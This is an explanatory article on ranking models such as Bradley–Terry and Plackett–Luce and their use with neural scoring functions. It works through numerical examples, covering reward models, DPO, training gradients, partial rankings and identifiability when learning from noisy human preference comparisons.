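# Neural scoring functions in ranking models and learning from noisy human preferences

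## What does it mean to score items from their features inside a ranking model?

A ranking model is a probability model for orderings. It assigns each item a hidden number, its score, and items with higher scores tend to come first. Psychologists built early ranking models to measure how people judge things like handwriting, economists adapted them to choices between travel modes, and engineers use them to order search results. Much of the training of AI language models also uses them, with answers to a prompt as the items and people supplying the orderings.

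A typical record in that setting contains a prompt, two answers from a language model, and a rater's choice of the better answer. The rater is a person or sometimes another model, and doesn't record how good either answer is. A ranking model treats the choice as evidence about the difference between the two answers' hidden scores, called the margin.

### From scores to probabilities

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns a margin into a win probability. If answer i has score sᵢ and answer j has score sⱼ, then

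P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the margin. At a margin of 0, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. The higher-scoring answer's chance is 73.1% at a margin of 1 and 88.1% at a margin of 2. It never reaches 100%, so the lower-scoring answer always has some chance of winning.

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings of any length by filling the places in order from the top. Each place goes to one of the remaining items with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. With two items, the first choice determines the whole ranking, so the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula.

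Take three answers A, B and C with scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. A comes first with probability 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665. If A is first, B beats C for second place with probability 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.731. The full order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The other five orders share the rest:

| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 |
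| B, A, C | 0.216 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 |

So even with scores this far apart, a rater who follows the model produces the "correct" order slightly less than half the time.

Building a ranking from the top down is an assumption that affects the probabilities. Tran, Phung and Venkatesh (2018), in *Choice by Elimination via Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in tournaments and many purchases the worst options drop out first. In their model, each item's chance of being eliminated next is proportional to the exponential of minus its score. The two procedures give the same probabilities for two items but can differ for three. On the same three scores as before, elimination puts A first with probability 0.702 instead of 0.665.

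### Where the formulas come from

The exponentials follow from the simple assumption that the rater perceives each item's score plus some random error and ranks the items by these perceived scores.

The idea goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Thurstone published *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He started from the fact that observers are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two specimens of handwriting several times will not always prefer the same one. Thurstone concluded that the excellence an observer perceives in a specimen fluctuates around a typical value, and he defined the scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. In the simplest version, Case V, the fluctuations have the same standard deviation for every specimen. In units of that standard deviation, the margin between two specimens is 1.414 times x, where x is the point on the standard normal curve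 with an area to its left equal to the first specimen's observed share of wins. If an observer prefers the first specimen 76% of the time, x is 0.707 and the specimens are one unit apart.

Plackett–Luce comes out of the same picture with a different error. The Gumbel distribution, which older papers call the double exponential, is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof, which credits the result to Holman and Marley. A standard Gumbel error equals −log Y, where Y is a random waiting time with an exponential distribution and an average of 1. The perceived value of item i is then

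sᵢ − log Yᵢ = −log(Yᵢ / exp(sᵢ)),

and the item with the highest perceived value is the one with the smallest Yᵢ / exp(sᵢ). That quantity is itself an exponential waiting time, now with rate exp(sᵢ). The comparison has become a race between alarm clocks, in which a higher score makes a clock tend to ring sooner. In such a race the chance that clock i rings first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is exactly the Plackett–Luce rule for first place. Exponential waiting times also have no memory. Once the first clock has rung, the others carry on as though they had just started, and the same rule settles second place and every place after it.

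The choice between normal and Gumbel errors makes very little difference for pairs. If the two kinds of error have equal variance, a margin of 1 gives a win probability of 0.709 with normal errors and 0.731 with Gumbel errors, and a margin of 2 gives 0.865 and 0.881. It would take a great many comparisons to tell these apart. Yellott also proved that pairwise probabilities cannot identify the Gumbel distribution even in principle, because other, strange error distributions produce exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities. But with choices among three items, only Gumbel errors reproduce the Plackett–Luce rule among models whose errors are independent and have the same shape.

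Convenience did much to make Gumbel errors the usual choice in practice. With normal errors, the probability that one item beats several others is an integral with no simple formula. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of economists' choice models, described computing it numerically as demanding for four or five options and impractical beyond that. Computers are faster now, but the Gumbel formula, which needs only exponentials and a sum, is still much easier to work with. Yellott gives a more principled argument. Suppose someone chooses between a coffee, a tea and a milk, and then between ten identical coffees, ten identical teas and ten identical milks. The chance of choosing coffee should presumably stay the same. Among models with independent errors, only the Gumbel version guarantees this.

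The preference model includes random error, so when A leads B by a margin of 1, raters are still expected to choose B in 27% of comparisons. Careless clicks and systematic misjudgments add further errors, and much of the difficulty in learning from human comparisons is distinguishing these from the expected randomness.

### What the scores do and do not fix

Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 describe A, B and C as well as 2, 1 and 0 do, because the constant cancels in every fraction. The scores are therefore identifiable only up to an added constant, which means that unlimited data would determine the differences between them but not the constant. Thurstone already treated the zero point of the scale as arbitrary and set one specimen to zero. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) fixes the constant differently,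 by rescaling the exponentials of the scores so that they sum to 1. For A, B and C this gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, which are also their chances of coming first.

Multiplying the scores changes the probabilities. If A, B and C had scores 4, 2 and 0, A would come first with probability 0.867. The margins between scores therefore depend on how consistently raters choose, as well as which item they favour. Doubling a rater's random error has exactly the same effect on their choices as halving the margins.

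The other property is that the odds between two items depend only on the margin between them, not on which other items are being ranked. Economists call this independence from irrelevant alternatives. In the example, A is 0.665 / 0.245 = 2.72 times as likely as B to come first, and the odds between them are still 2.72 if C is removed. In data that consist only of pairs, the property takes the form of a multiplication rule: the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C. Here that is 2.72 × 2.72 = 7.39, which matches the 88.1% chance that A beats C.

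The property greatly reduces the data needed. Yellott counts 2ⁿ − (n + 1) separate probability distributions in a complete choice experiment with n items, one for each set of two or more items. Ten items give 1,013 distributions, and Plackett–Luce describes them all with nine free parameters (ten scores, less the arbitrary constant).

The assumption that adding an option leaves the odds between existing options unchanged can be wrong, and McFadden calls it "sometimes undesirable". In the usual counterexample, a commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus the other half. A blue bus is then added, identical except for its colour. Because the odds between the car and the red bus must stay the same, the model assigns each of the three options a probability of one third. A sensible forecast would leave the car at one half and split the rest between the buses. Near-duplicate answers to a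 prompt raise the same problem. The *Conclusion* of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences lists the bus problem among the practical challenges of the method, along with raters who differ in their tastes.

Differing tastes can make a group's pooled choices violate the model even when each rater follows it. Suppose half the raters like long answers and half like short ones. Answers L₁ and L₂ are long and S is short. Raters who like long answers give each long answer nine times the odds of the short one, and the other raters do the reverse. When the choice is between L₁ and S, the pool splits evenly. When all three are offered, L₁ comes first 28% of the time and S 44%, so the odds of L₁ against S fall from 1 to 0.65. No single set of scores can reproduce both results. Thurstone recognized this problem and said that the method could pool judgments from a group, provided that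 prejudices for or against particular elements of a specimen did not split the group.

Some ranking models don't use scores. The Mallows model, as Thies and colleagues define it, has one central ranking, and a ranking's probability falls exponentially with its distance from that centre. The distance is commonly the number of pairs of items that the two rankings put in opposite order. Because the model has no separate number for each item, it has no obvious place for a function that scores items one at a time.

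### From one number per item to a function of features

So far each item's score has been its own free parameter. That works when the same items are compared repeatedly, as in a chess league or a fixed set of handwriting specimens. It fails for answers written by a language model, because most of them appear in only one comparison. A separate score for such an answer would be based on that single comparison and couldn't be used to score any other answer.

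To fix this, we replace sᵢ with f(xᵢ), where xᵢ is a list of the item's features, or measurable properties, and f is a single scoring function that computes any item's score from its features. The ranking model uses these scores as before, but the unknowns are now the parameters of f, which all the items share.

Suppose an answer has two features, the number of parts of the question it addresses and the number of factual errors it contains, and f is the first minus the second. Answer A addresses two parts with no errors, B two parts with one error, and C one part with one error, so their scores are 2, 1 and 0, as before. A new answer D that addresses three parts with no errors scores 3, and the model predicts that D beats A 73.1% of the time, even though no rater has seen D.

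Features may describe the items or the person choosing. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, call the first case object preferences and the second label preferences. In an example of the first, ingredients and cooking methods explain which dish someone likes. In an example of the second, age and occupation explain whether someone takes the train or drives. For language models, the features come from the prompt and the answer together, because a good answer to one question may be a bad answer to another.

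Economists began scoring options from their features early, using linear functions. In the multinomial logit model of McFadden's survey, an option's score is a weighted sum of its features, and the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as the first step of Plackett–Luce. McFadden noted that the features could themselves be complicated functions of the raw data, and that with enough such terms the weighted sum could approximate any smooth scoring function. So by 1976 the model was flexible in principle, but the analyst had to decide which terms to include.

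Later researchers looked for ways to learn the form of the scoring function from data. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a progression from splines (curves joined from simple pieces) to support vector machines and Gaussian processes, which place a probability distribution over possible scoring functions. In parallel, web search researchers trained neural networks to rank documents. A neural network passes the features through successive layers of weights, which are adjusted during training to combine the features in useful ways.

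Tran and colleagues used a deep network to compute the item scores in the Plackett–Luce likelihood. Their data came from a public Yahoo web search contest, with about 426,000 training documents and 519 precomputed features for each query-document pair. They kept the ranking model fixed and changed only the scoring function. On a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top places, a linear function reached 0.671, an ensemble of decision trees 0.673 and the deep network 0.688. These gains are modest, and the features had been prepared by hand, which leaves a network far less to learn than raw text would.

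### Reward models and DPO

A reward model is a scoring function for answers to a prompt. Developers fit it to human preferences, then use it to train a language model or to select among the language model's outputs. In the most common procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train the reward model first and then use its scores to train the language model. One advantage of separating these steps, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), is that developers can evaluate the reward model on its own.

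*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard design for a reward model, which starts from an existing language model. The network processes the prompt x and the answer y and produces a long list of internal numbers at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word). A small added layer takes a weighted sum of those numbers to give the score r(x, y). This is McFadden's linear scoring function with features that the network has learned from text. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the margin r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) into the probability that a rater prefers y₁. Most reward models learn from such pairs, though the early Starling models used the Plackett–Luce formula on longer rankings.

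Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change any predicted comparison. If an answer to one question scores 5 and an answer to another scores 3, the comparisons alone don't show that the first answer is better.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same freedom to do away with the separate reward model. The derivation begins with the usual goal of RLHF, which is to raise the average reward while keeping the language model close to a fixed reference version of itself. A constant β sets the price of moving away. For any reward r, the best possible language model π* gives an answer the probability

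π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so we can't compute it in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it adds the same constant to the score of every answer and cancels out of the margin between two answers. The rest of the score can be computed using the language model itself. It is β times the log of the ratio between the language model's probability for the answer and the reference model's. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model until they fit the raters' choices.

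With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 between A and B means that training has raised the probability of A relative to B by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so small shifts at many tokens can produce a factor this large. Lambert stresses that DPO is still learning a reward model. It therefore relies on the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model, including its assumption about how raters err.

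## How is a scoring network trained through a ranking likelihood?

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps so that the ranking model gives a higher probability to the rankings that raters produced. In each step, the network scores every item in a ranking, and the Plackett–Luce formula turns those scores into a probability for the observed order. Differentiating this probability shows how a small change in each score would affect it, and the chain rule is then used to work out how to change each weight.

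### One training step

Suppose a rater ranks answers A, B and C, which again have scores 2, 1 and 0, in the order B, A, C. The network computes all three scores with the same weights. Under the Plackett–Luce model, B takes first place with probability 0.245, and A then beats C with probability 0.881, so the observed order has probability 0.216.

The loss, which training tries to reduce, is minus the natural logarithm of this probability. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, here 1.408 + 0.127 = 1.535. In general, if π₁ is the item in first place, π₂ the item in second place and so on, the loss is

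L = Σₖ [ −s(πₖ) + log Σ_{j≥k} exp(s(πⱼ)) ].

There is one term for each stage k of the ranking, and the inner sum runs over the items still available at that stage.

The gradient is the list of derivatives of L, one for each score. At each stage, the term −s(πₖ) contributes −1 to the derivative for the item that the rater chose, and nothing for the others. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to sᵢ is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of the exponentials, which is the model's probability of choosing item i at that stage. Altogether,

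∂L/∂sᵢ = Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ),

where pᵢₖ is the predicted probability that item i takes place k, given the items that remain, and yᵢₖ is 1 if the item did take that place and 0 if it did not. In words, the derivative is the predicted choice minus the observed choice, summed over the stages. For the order B, A, C it works out as follows:

| Answer | First place | Second place | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
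| A | 0.665 − 0 | 0.881 − 1 | 0.546 |
| B | 0.245 − 1 | already placed | −0.755 |
| C | 0.090 − 0 | 0.119 − 0 | 0.209 |

The three gradients sum to zero because the predicted probabilities at each stage add up to 1, and so do the observed choices. This is equivalent to the arbitrary constant in the previous section, where adding the same amount to every score leaves the loss unchanged.

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this ranking calls for a higher score for B and lower scores for A and C. But the scores are not free to move separately, because they all depend on the same weights. The scoring function from the previous section is small enough to follow by hand. It has a weight of 1 on the number of parts of the question that an answer addresses and a weight of −1 on the number of errors. Answer A has features (2, 0), B has (2, 1) and C has (1, 1). To get the derivative for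 a weight, multiply each score's gradient by the feature attached to that weight, and add up:

- for the parts weight, 0.546 × 2 − 0.755 × 2 + 0.209 × 1 = −0.209
- for the errors weight, 0.546 × 0 − 0.755 × 1 + 0.209 × 1 = −0.546

With a step size of 0.5, the weights become 1.105 and −0.727. The new scores of A, B and C are 2.21, 1.48 and 0.38, and the probability of the order B, A, C rises from 0.216 to 0.254. Because the rater put an answer with an error first, the update reduced the penalty for errors. It also raised the score of answer D, which addresses three parts with no errors, from 3 to 3.31, although D wasn't in the ranking.

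A deep network works in the same way with many more weights. Tran and colleagues write the change in the weights θ as

θ ← θ − (μ/N) Σₖ (∂L/∂f(xₖ)) · (∂f(xₖ)/∂θ),

where μ is the step size and N the number of items. The first factor is the gradient just derived. The second is the effect of the weights on the score, which backpropagation computes by working from the network's output back through its layers. The ranking model supplies only one number per item, so engineers can change the network without changing the ranking model, or the reverse. In DPO the score is β times a log-probability ratio, and the second factor is then β times the derivative of the answer's log-probability.

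### The loss for two answers

A comparison of two answers has only one stage. If Δ is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one, the loss becomes

L = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ)),

where σ is the logistic function. This is the standard reward-model loss, and Lambert notes that both forms appear in the literature. The gradient is −(1 − σ(Δ)) for the preferred answer and the same number with a plus sign for the rejected one.

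| Margin Δ | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 0.993 |
| −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Pairs that the network already orders correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect on the weights, while wrongly ordered pairs have a large effect, though the gradient with respect to the score difference never exceeds 1 in magnitude. In *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005) expected this limit to make the loss more robust to noisy labels than a squared error, whose gradient keeps growing with the size of the mistake. The protection is only partial, because a wrong label on an easy pair still produces close to the largest possible gradient.

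The loss also accepts labels between 0 and 1. If P is the target probability that the first answer wins, and Δ is now the first score minus the second, the derivative of the loss with respect to the first score is σ(Δ) − P. P can be a soft label, meaning the share of raters who preferred the first answer, and a tie becomes P = 0.5. Burges and colleagues added tied pairs to artificial training data and found almost no effect. With 5,000 training items, the network ordered 69.0% of test pairs correctly without the ties and 68.8% with them.

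### Why margins can grow without limit

The ranking loss is convex in the scores, meaning a straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface. Each −s(πₖ) is linear and the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, so their sum is convex. Gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum of the loss as a function of the scores. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008) list convexity among the advantages of the Plackett–Luce loss in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*. Their network was linear, so the loss was also convex in the weights.

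Adding a layer makes the loss non-convex in the weights. Suppose the score is a × b × x, with two weights a and b, and the preferred answer has x = 1 while the rejected one has x = 0. The margin is 1 and the loss is 0.313 both when a = b = 1 and when a = b = −1. At the midpoint, a = b = 0, the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693, but a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. So for a deep network, the loss being convex in the margin doesn't guarantee that training finds the best weights, and the result may depend on where training starts.

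Convexity doesn't guarantee that a best set of scores exists. The loss for a single comparison keeps falling as the margin grows, but never reaches zero. If a scoring function puts every training pair in the recorded order, doubling all its scores always reduces the loss on every pair, so no finite scores minimize the loss. Burges and colleagues made the related observation that no finite scores can reproduce a ranking whose pairwise probabilities all equal 1.

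Disagreement between labels normally keeps margins finite. If raters compare the same two answers 100 times and the first wins 73 times, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.99. But most answers in reward-model data appear in only one comparison, and a large network can have enough weights to fit each label separately, including the wrong ones. In that case, increasing the margins always lowers the loss.

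The margin Δ between two scores grows more and more slowly during training, since the gradient shrinks roughly as exp(−Δ). If the two scores were free parameters, small steps of gradient descent would need about 145 times as long to take the margin from 0 to 10 as from 0 to 5. Stopping early is therefore an effective way to limit the margins, and according to Lambert the most common practice is to train for a single epoch, or one pass through the training data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) penalized large weights, adjusting the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. With either method, the size of the learned margins depends on the training settings as well as on how consistently raters choose.

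### Whole rankings or pairs

When a rater ranks K answers, developers can use the full Plackett–Luce likelihood or split the ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and apply the two-answer loss to each. The order B, A, C splits into B over A, B over C and A over C. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the average loss over these pairs has gradients of 0.204 for A, −0.333 for B and 0.129 for C. The signs match those of the full likelihood, but C accounts for 39% of the downward change in scores, compared with 28% under the full likelihood.

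Splitting complete rankings into pairs still finds the right scores given enough data, even though the pairs are not independent. If B is ahead of A and A is ahead of C, for example, B must be ahead of C. In the previous section's table of six possible orders, the three that place A ahead of B have a combined probability of 0.731, which is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability for a margin of 1. The same holds for every pair, so the average gradient is zero at the true scores. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) describes the split likelihood as an estimator that ignores the dependence between pairs but still matches the right averages. This assumes that raters follow the Plackett–Luce model. If they don't, the two methods can give different scores even with unlimited data.

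Splitting can produce wrong margins when rankings are incomplete. Suppose raters only name the worst of the three answers, and they name C 70.2% of the time, B 24.5% and A 5.3%. Each time they name C, splitting produces the pairs A over C and B over C. It produces A over B only when B is worst and B over A only when A is worst, so the recorded odds of A over B are 0.245 to 0.053, or 4.6, while the true odds are 2.7. Even with unlimited data, the fitted margins are 1.52 between A and B and 1.05 between B and C, when both should be 1. This happens because the rater's answer determines which pairs enter the data.

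If raters name only the best answer, splitting their choice into pairs gives the correct odds of recording A over B, 0.665 to 0.245. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) describes a general version, position-k breaking, which compares the item in place k with every item below it.

It is common to take every pair that a partial ordering implies and weight all the pairs equally. Khetan and Oh (2016) explain in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* that this leaves an error that no amount of data removes. They instead first look for separators, items that divide the others into a group above and a group below, and build comparisons from those.

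### Partial rankings

The full likelihood can handle incomplete rankings by adding the probabilities of every complete order that fits the data. If a rater says only that C is worst, the orders ABC and BAC both fit, and their probabilities sum to 0.486 + 0.216 = 0.702. Fitting scores to this sum avoids the error from splitting.

The sum quickly becomes impossible to compute for longer lists. *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (Ma, Yi and colleagues, 2021) considers data that sort items into ordered groups without ranking the items inside each group. Clicks on a page of recommendations have this form, with the clicked items in one group and everything else in a lower one. A top group of 20 items has 20! possible internal orders, more than 10¹⁸. The easy case is a top-K ranking, which gives the exact order of the first K items and leaves the rest unranked. Its likelihood is the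 product of the first K factors of the Plackett–Luce formula, and the unranked items appear only in the denominators.

Ma and colleagues found a shortcut through the random errors behind the model. In the race between alarm clocks from the previous section, group G beats group H if every clock in G rings before the first clock in H. Let W be the sum of exp(sⱼ) over the items in H. The first clock in H rings at a random time T, and u = exp(−W·T) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Given u, the clock of item i in G has already rung with probability 1 − u^(exp(sᵢ)/W). The probability that G beats H is therefore

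∫₀¹ Πᵢ (1 − u^(exp(sᵢ)/W)) du,

with the product running over the items in G. For A and B against C, this gives 0.702 again.

A computer can approximate this integral, and similar integrals for the gradients, in time that grows with the cube of the group size. This let Ma and colleagues train neural networks to rank millions of items. They tested the method on tagging tasks, in which a document's correct tags form the top group. It performed best where documents had relatively many correct tags.

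Xia and colleagues used a much cruder solution. Their medical search data had only three grades of relevance, so for each query they picked one random order consistent with the grades and trained on it as though it were the true order.

### The same likelihood in survival analysis

Medical statisticians also use the Plackett–Luce formula to model survival. In the Cox proportional hazards model, published in 1972, a patient's hazard is their rate of dying at a given moment if they are still alive. It equals a shared baseline rate, which may change over time in any way, multiplied by exp(f(x)), where x lists the patient's features. When a death occurs, the probability that it is patient i's is exp(f(xᵢ)) divided by the sum of exp(f(x)) over everyone alive just before the death, because the baseline rate cancels. The product of these probabilities over all the deaths is Cox's partial likelihood,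 which is the Plackett–Luce probability of the order in which the patients died.

*Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (Nagpal, 2025) points out this equivalence and extends it to reward models and DPO. The alarm clocks are the special case in which the baseline rate is constant. The unranked items in a top-K ranking are like patients who outlive the study, because they appear in the denominators but never in a numerator.

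In the survival analogy, a high f means an early death, so a high-scoring item has a low value on the underlying scale. This fits one of Nagpal's examples, the running time of AI-written code, where lower is better. On a five-star scale, where higher is better, the same formula removes the worst item first, which gives the elimination model of Tran and colleagues. They derived it from the Gompertz distribution, which has proportional hazards.

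Proportional hazards require the ratio between two items' hazards to stay constant along the whole scale, so their distributions of perceived value can't cross. An answer that divides opinion breaks this rule. Suppose half the raters love it and half hate it, while everyone is lukewarm about two other answers. The divisive answer wins half its comparisons against either of them, so three equal scores fit every pair perfectly. In rankings of all three, equal scores predict that the divisive answer comes second a third of the time, but it never does. Nagpal warns that reward models and DPO are likely to misestimate preferences on polarizing subjects for this reason. The warning is sound, though the paper has no experiment measuring the size of the error. Where developers also have absolute ratings, Nagpal suggests estimating the baseline with a method from survival analysis, which would recover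 the whole distribution of an answer's value.

### From web search to reward models

Neural ranking losses came out of web search. Burges and colleagues at Microsoft built RankNet, which applied the two-item loss to a neural network. For each pair of documents, they ran the network on each document, stored the intermediate results and subtracted one set of derivatives from the other. They first tested it on artificial items whose true ranking came from a random two-layer network. After training on 100 items, a linear function and a two-layer network both ordered about 82% of test pairs correctly. After 12,500 items, the linear function reached 90.1% and the two-layer network 97.7%. When a random polynomial supplied the true ranking, both stayed near 69%, so the network's extra flexibility helped only when it could represent the pattern and had enough data to learn it. According to Microsoft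 Research's retrospective *RankNet*, the system became the first of three generations of ranking algorithms that Microsoft shipped in its search engine.

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007) argued in *Learning to Rank* that training on pairs ignores that a search engine has to produce a list. Their method, ListNet, converts the relevance grades into target scores and compares two Plackett–Luce distributions over rankings, one based on these targets and the other on the network's scores. An exact comparison covers every possible order, so in practice they compared only each document's probability of coming first.

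A year later, Xia and colleagues proposed ListMLE, which uses the full Plackett–Luce likelihood of one observed order, as in the worked step above. Its computation time grows linearly with the length of the list, and it needs no target scores. On artificial lists of 15 items, ListMLE put 92% of the test lists in exactly the right order. ListNet's figure was between 77% and 92%, depending on the formula used to turn ranks into target scores.

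Search engineers then moved away from likelihoods. *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (Oosterhuis, 2021) explains that this was partly because ListNet and ListMLE assume a single best order for each query, when there are often several, and don't directly improve the measures engineers use to judge a results page. LambdaRank, a successor to RankNet, weights each pair by how much swapping the two documents would change such a measure. *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART* (Burges, 2010) reports that an ensemble of models trained with LambdaMART, the decision-tree version of LambdaRank, won a track of the 2010 Yahoo contest.

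Tran and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2016, returned to likelihoods with deeper networks. They preferred their elimination model because, they argued, training with Plackett–Luce goes partly toward separating items far down the list, whereas elimination leaves only the best items in the final stages. In the Yahoo tests, switching from Plackett–Luce to elimination added 0.009 to the ranking measure for both the linear function and the deep network. Replacing the linear function with the deep network added about twice as much.

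Christiano and colleagues applied the two-item loss to behaviour. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip. The network gave each moment a reward, and a clip's score was the sum of its rewards. The ranking gradient was therefore the same for every moment's reward within a clip, so the network had to learn which moments mattered from many comparisons. Ties counted as half a win for each clip, and the probabilities allowed for a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random. For the simulated robots, they trained the reward function on 700 human comparisons.

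InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, brought longer rankings to language models. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had raters rank four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single epoch, fitting the training labels at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Each answer appeared in several pairs, so one pass through the data used it for up to eight separate updates. They solved this by processing all of a prompt's pairs together and averaging the losses. The network then scored each answer only once, and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved. Averaging also stops prompts with many answers from dominating the training.

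When all the answers to a prompt are in one batch, the full Plackett–Luce loss needs no more passes through the network than the pairwise loss does. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jiao and Jordan, 2023) describes this alternative for language models, but pairs remain the default. Raters often compare only two answers, in which case the full likelihood is the same as the pairwise one. When raters give graded ratings instead, developers usually reduce these to a winner and a loser. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a refinement for ties that averages the log-probabilities of the two possible outcomes, which is equivalent to using a soft label of 0.5.

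Developers have also tried to use the strength of a preference. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a number m from the margin inside the loss, giving −log σ(Δ − m), with a larger m for stronger preferences. For example, if the rater gave one answer 5 out of 5 and the other 2, m could be 3, and the loss would push the two scores further apart. Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because its benefit had diminished at larger scale. Lambert, writing in November 2026, finds that none of the many modifications to the pairwise loss has become established best practice. Some of them are aimed specifically at label noise, and a later section examines how well they work.

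Researchers are still finding new uses for the full likelihood outside language models. In *Learning to Rank Propagators in Constraint Programming*, Lojović and Nikolić (2026) used it to choose the order in which a puzzle-solving program runs its component algorithms. They couldn't tell how good each component was, but they could time the program under two orders. They used the Plackett–Luce model to turn a network's scores into probabilities for whole orders, and trained the network to favour the faster order of each pair. On 698 difficult test problems, the program solved 654 within the time limit with the learned orders and 634 with its default settings.

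## What does learning from features make possible, and what is proved about it?

Suppose a developer collects two answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and a rater judges each pair once. If every answer has its own free score, the developer must estimate 20,000 scores from 10,000 results. With one judgment per pair, no finite margin between the two scores fits best, and nothing links those scores to the scores for other prompts.

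A penalty on large scores would keep them finite, but all the winners would then share one score and all the losers another, so the scores would only repeat the labels.

### When comparisons connect the items

Free scores have a finite and unique best fit (up to the usual constant) if and only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other item. Ford proved this in 1957, and Han, Luo and Xu (2026) cite the result in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. If two items are compared only with each other, and only once, the condition fails because no chain leads from the loser back to the winner.

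The accuracy of a margin depends on how well the network connects the two items. Han and colleagues treat each comparison as an electrical resistor of one unit. Two items compared m times have a resistance of 1/m between them, resistances along a chain add up, and extra routes lower the total. With n items, their bound on the error of an estimated margin is, up to a constant,

√(R log n) + (log n)² / λ₂,

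where R is the resistance between the two items and λ₂, the spectral gap, is small when a few comparisons hold the network together.

Suppose raters compare A with B 1,000 times, B with C 1,000 times, and C with D once. The resistance between A and C is 0.002, although nobody compared them directly. The resistance between C and D is 1, and further comparisons among A, B and C do not reduce it.

If developers chose pairs at random from all 20,000 answers, the network would become connected at around log n, or 10, comparisons per answer. That is about 99,000 comparisons in total, nearly all between answers to different prompts. Han and colleagues' guarantee that every margin is accurate requires the number of comparisons per answer to grow faster than (log n)², which is 98 here.

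Public leaderboards that rank whole language models easily meet these conditions. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, cite one with 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. Reward-model data fall far short of this.

### How shared features replace those connections

With a shared scoring function, every comparison gives information about the same weights. In the small scoring function from the earlier sections, the true penalty is 1 per factual error. If the two answers in each pair differ by exactly one error, each comparison contributes 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.197 units of statistical information about the penalty. The 10,000 comparisons then give an estimate of the penalty with a standard error of 0.023, and this estimate applies equally to answers no rater has seen.

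What the data can determine now depends on the features instead of the connections. If no two compared answers differ in their number of errors, the data can't determine the penalty for errors. If the longer answer always has fewer errors, the data can't separate the effect of length from the effect of accuracy. Shared features make scores comparable across prompts only if the scoring function has no free term for the prompt, and a neural network can easily contain such a term.

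Economists use the same idea to predict purchases. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) models customers of an online wine retailer and treats a wine category that a customer has bought as preferred to one they haven't. Each score combines known attributes, such as region and price, with hidden factors learned from customers with similar rankings. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) also pools sparse comparisons across users, assuming that each user's scores are a smooth function of a few hidden item features.

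Chen and colleagues warn that the recorded comparisons are a selected sample. Customers can only choose among wines they come across, so popular wines are overrepresented and the model's scores may reflect exposure rather than taste. To correct for this, they estimate each pair's chance of appearing in the data and weight the pair by the inverse of that chance. Their model recommended wines better than a popularity ranking did, especially wines that were new to the customer.

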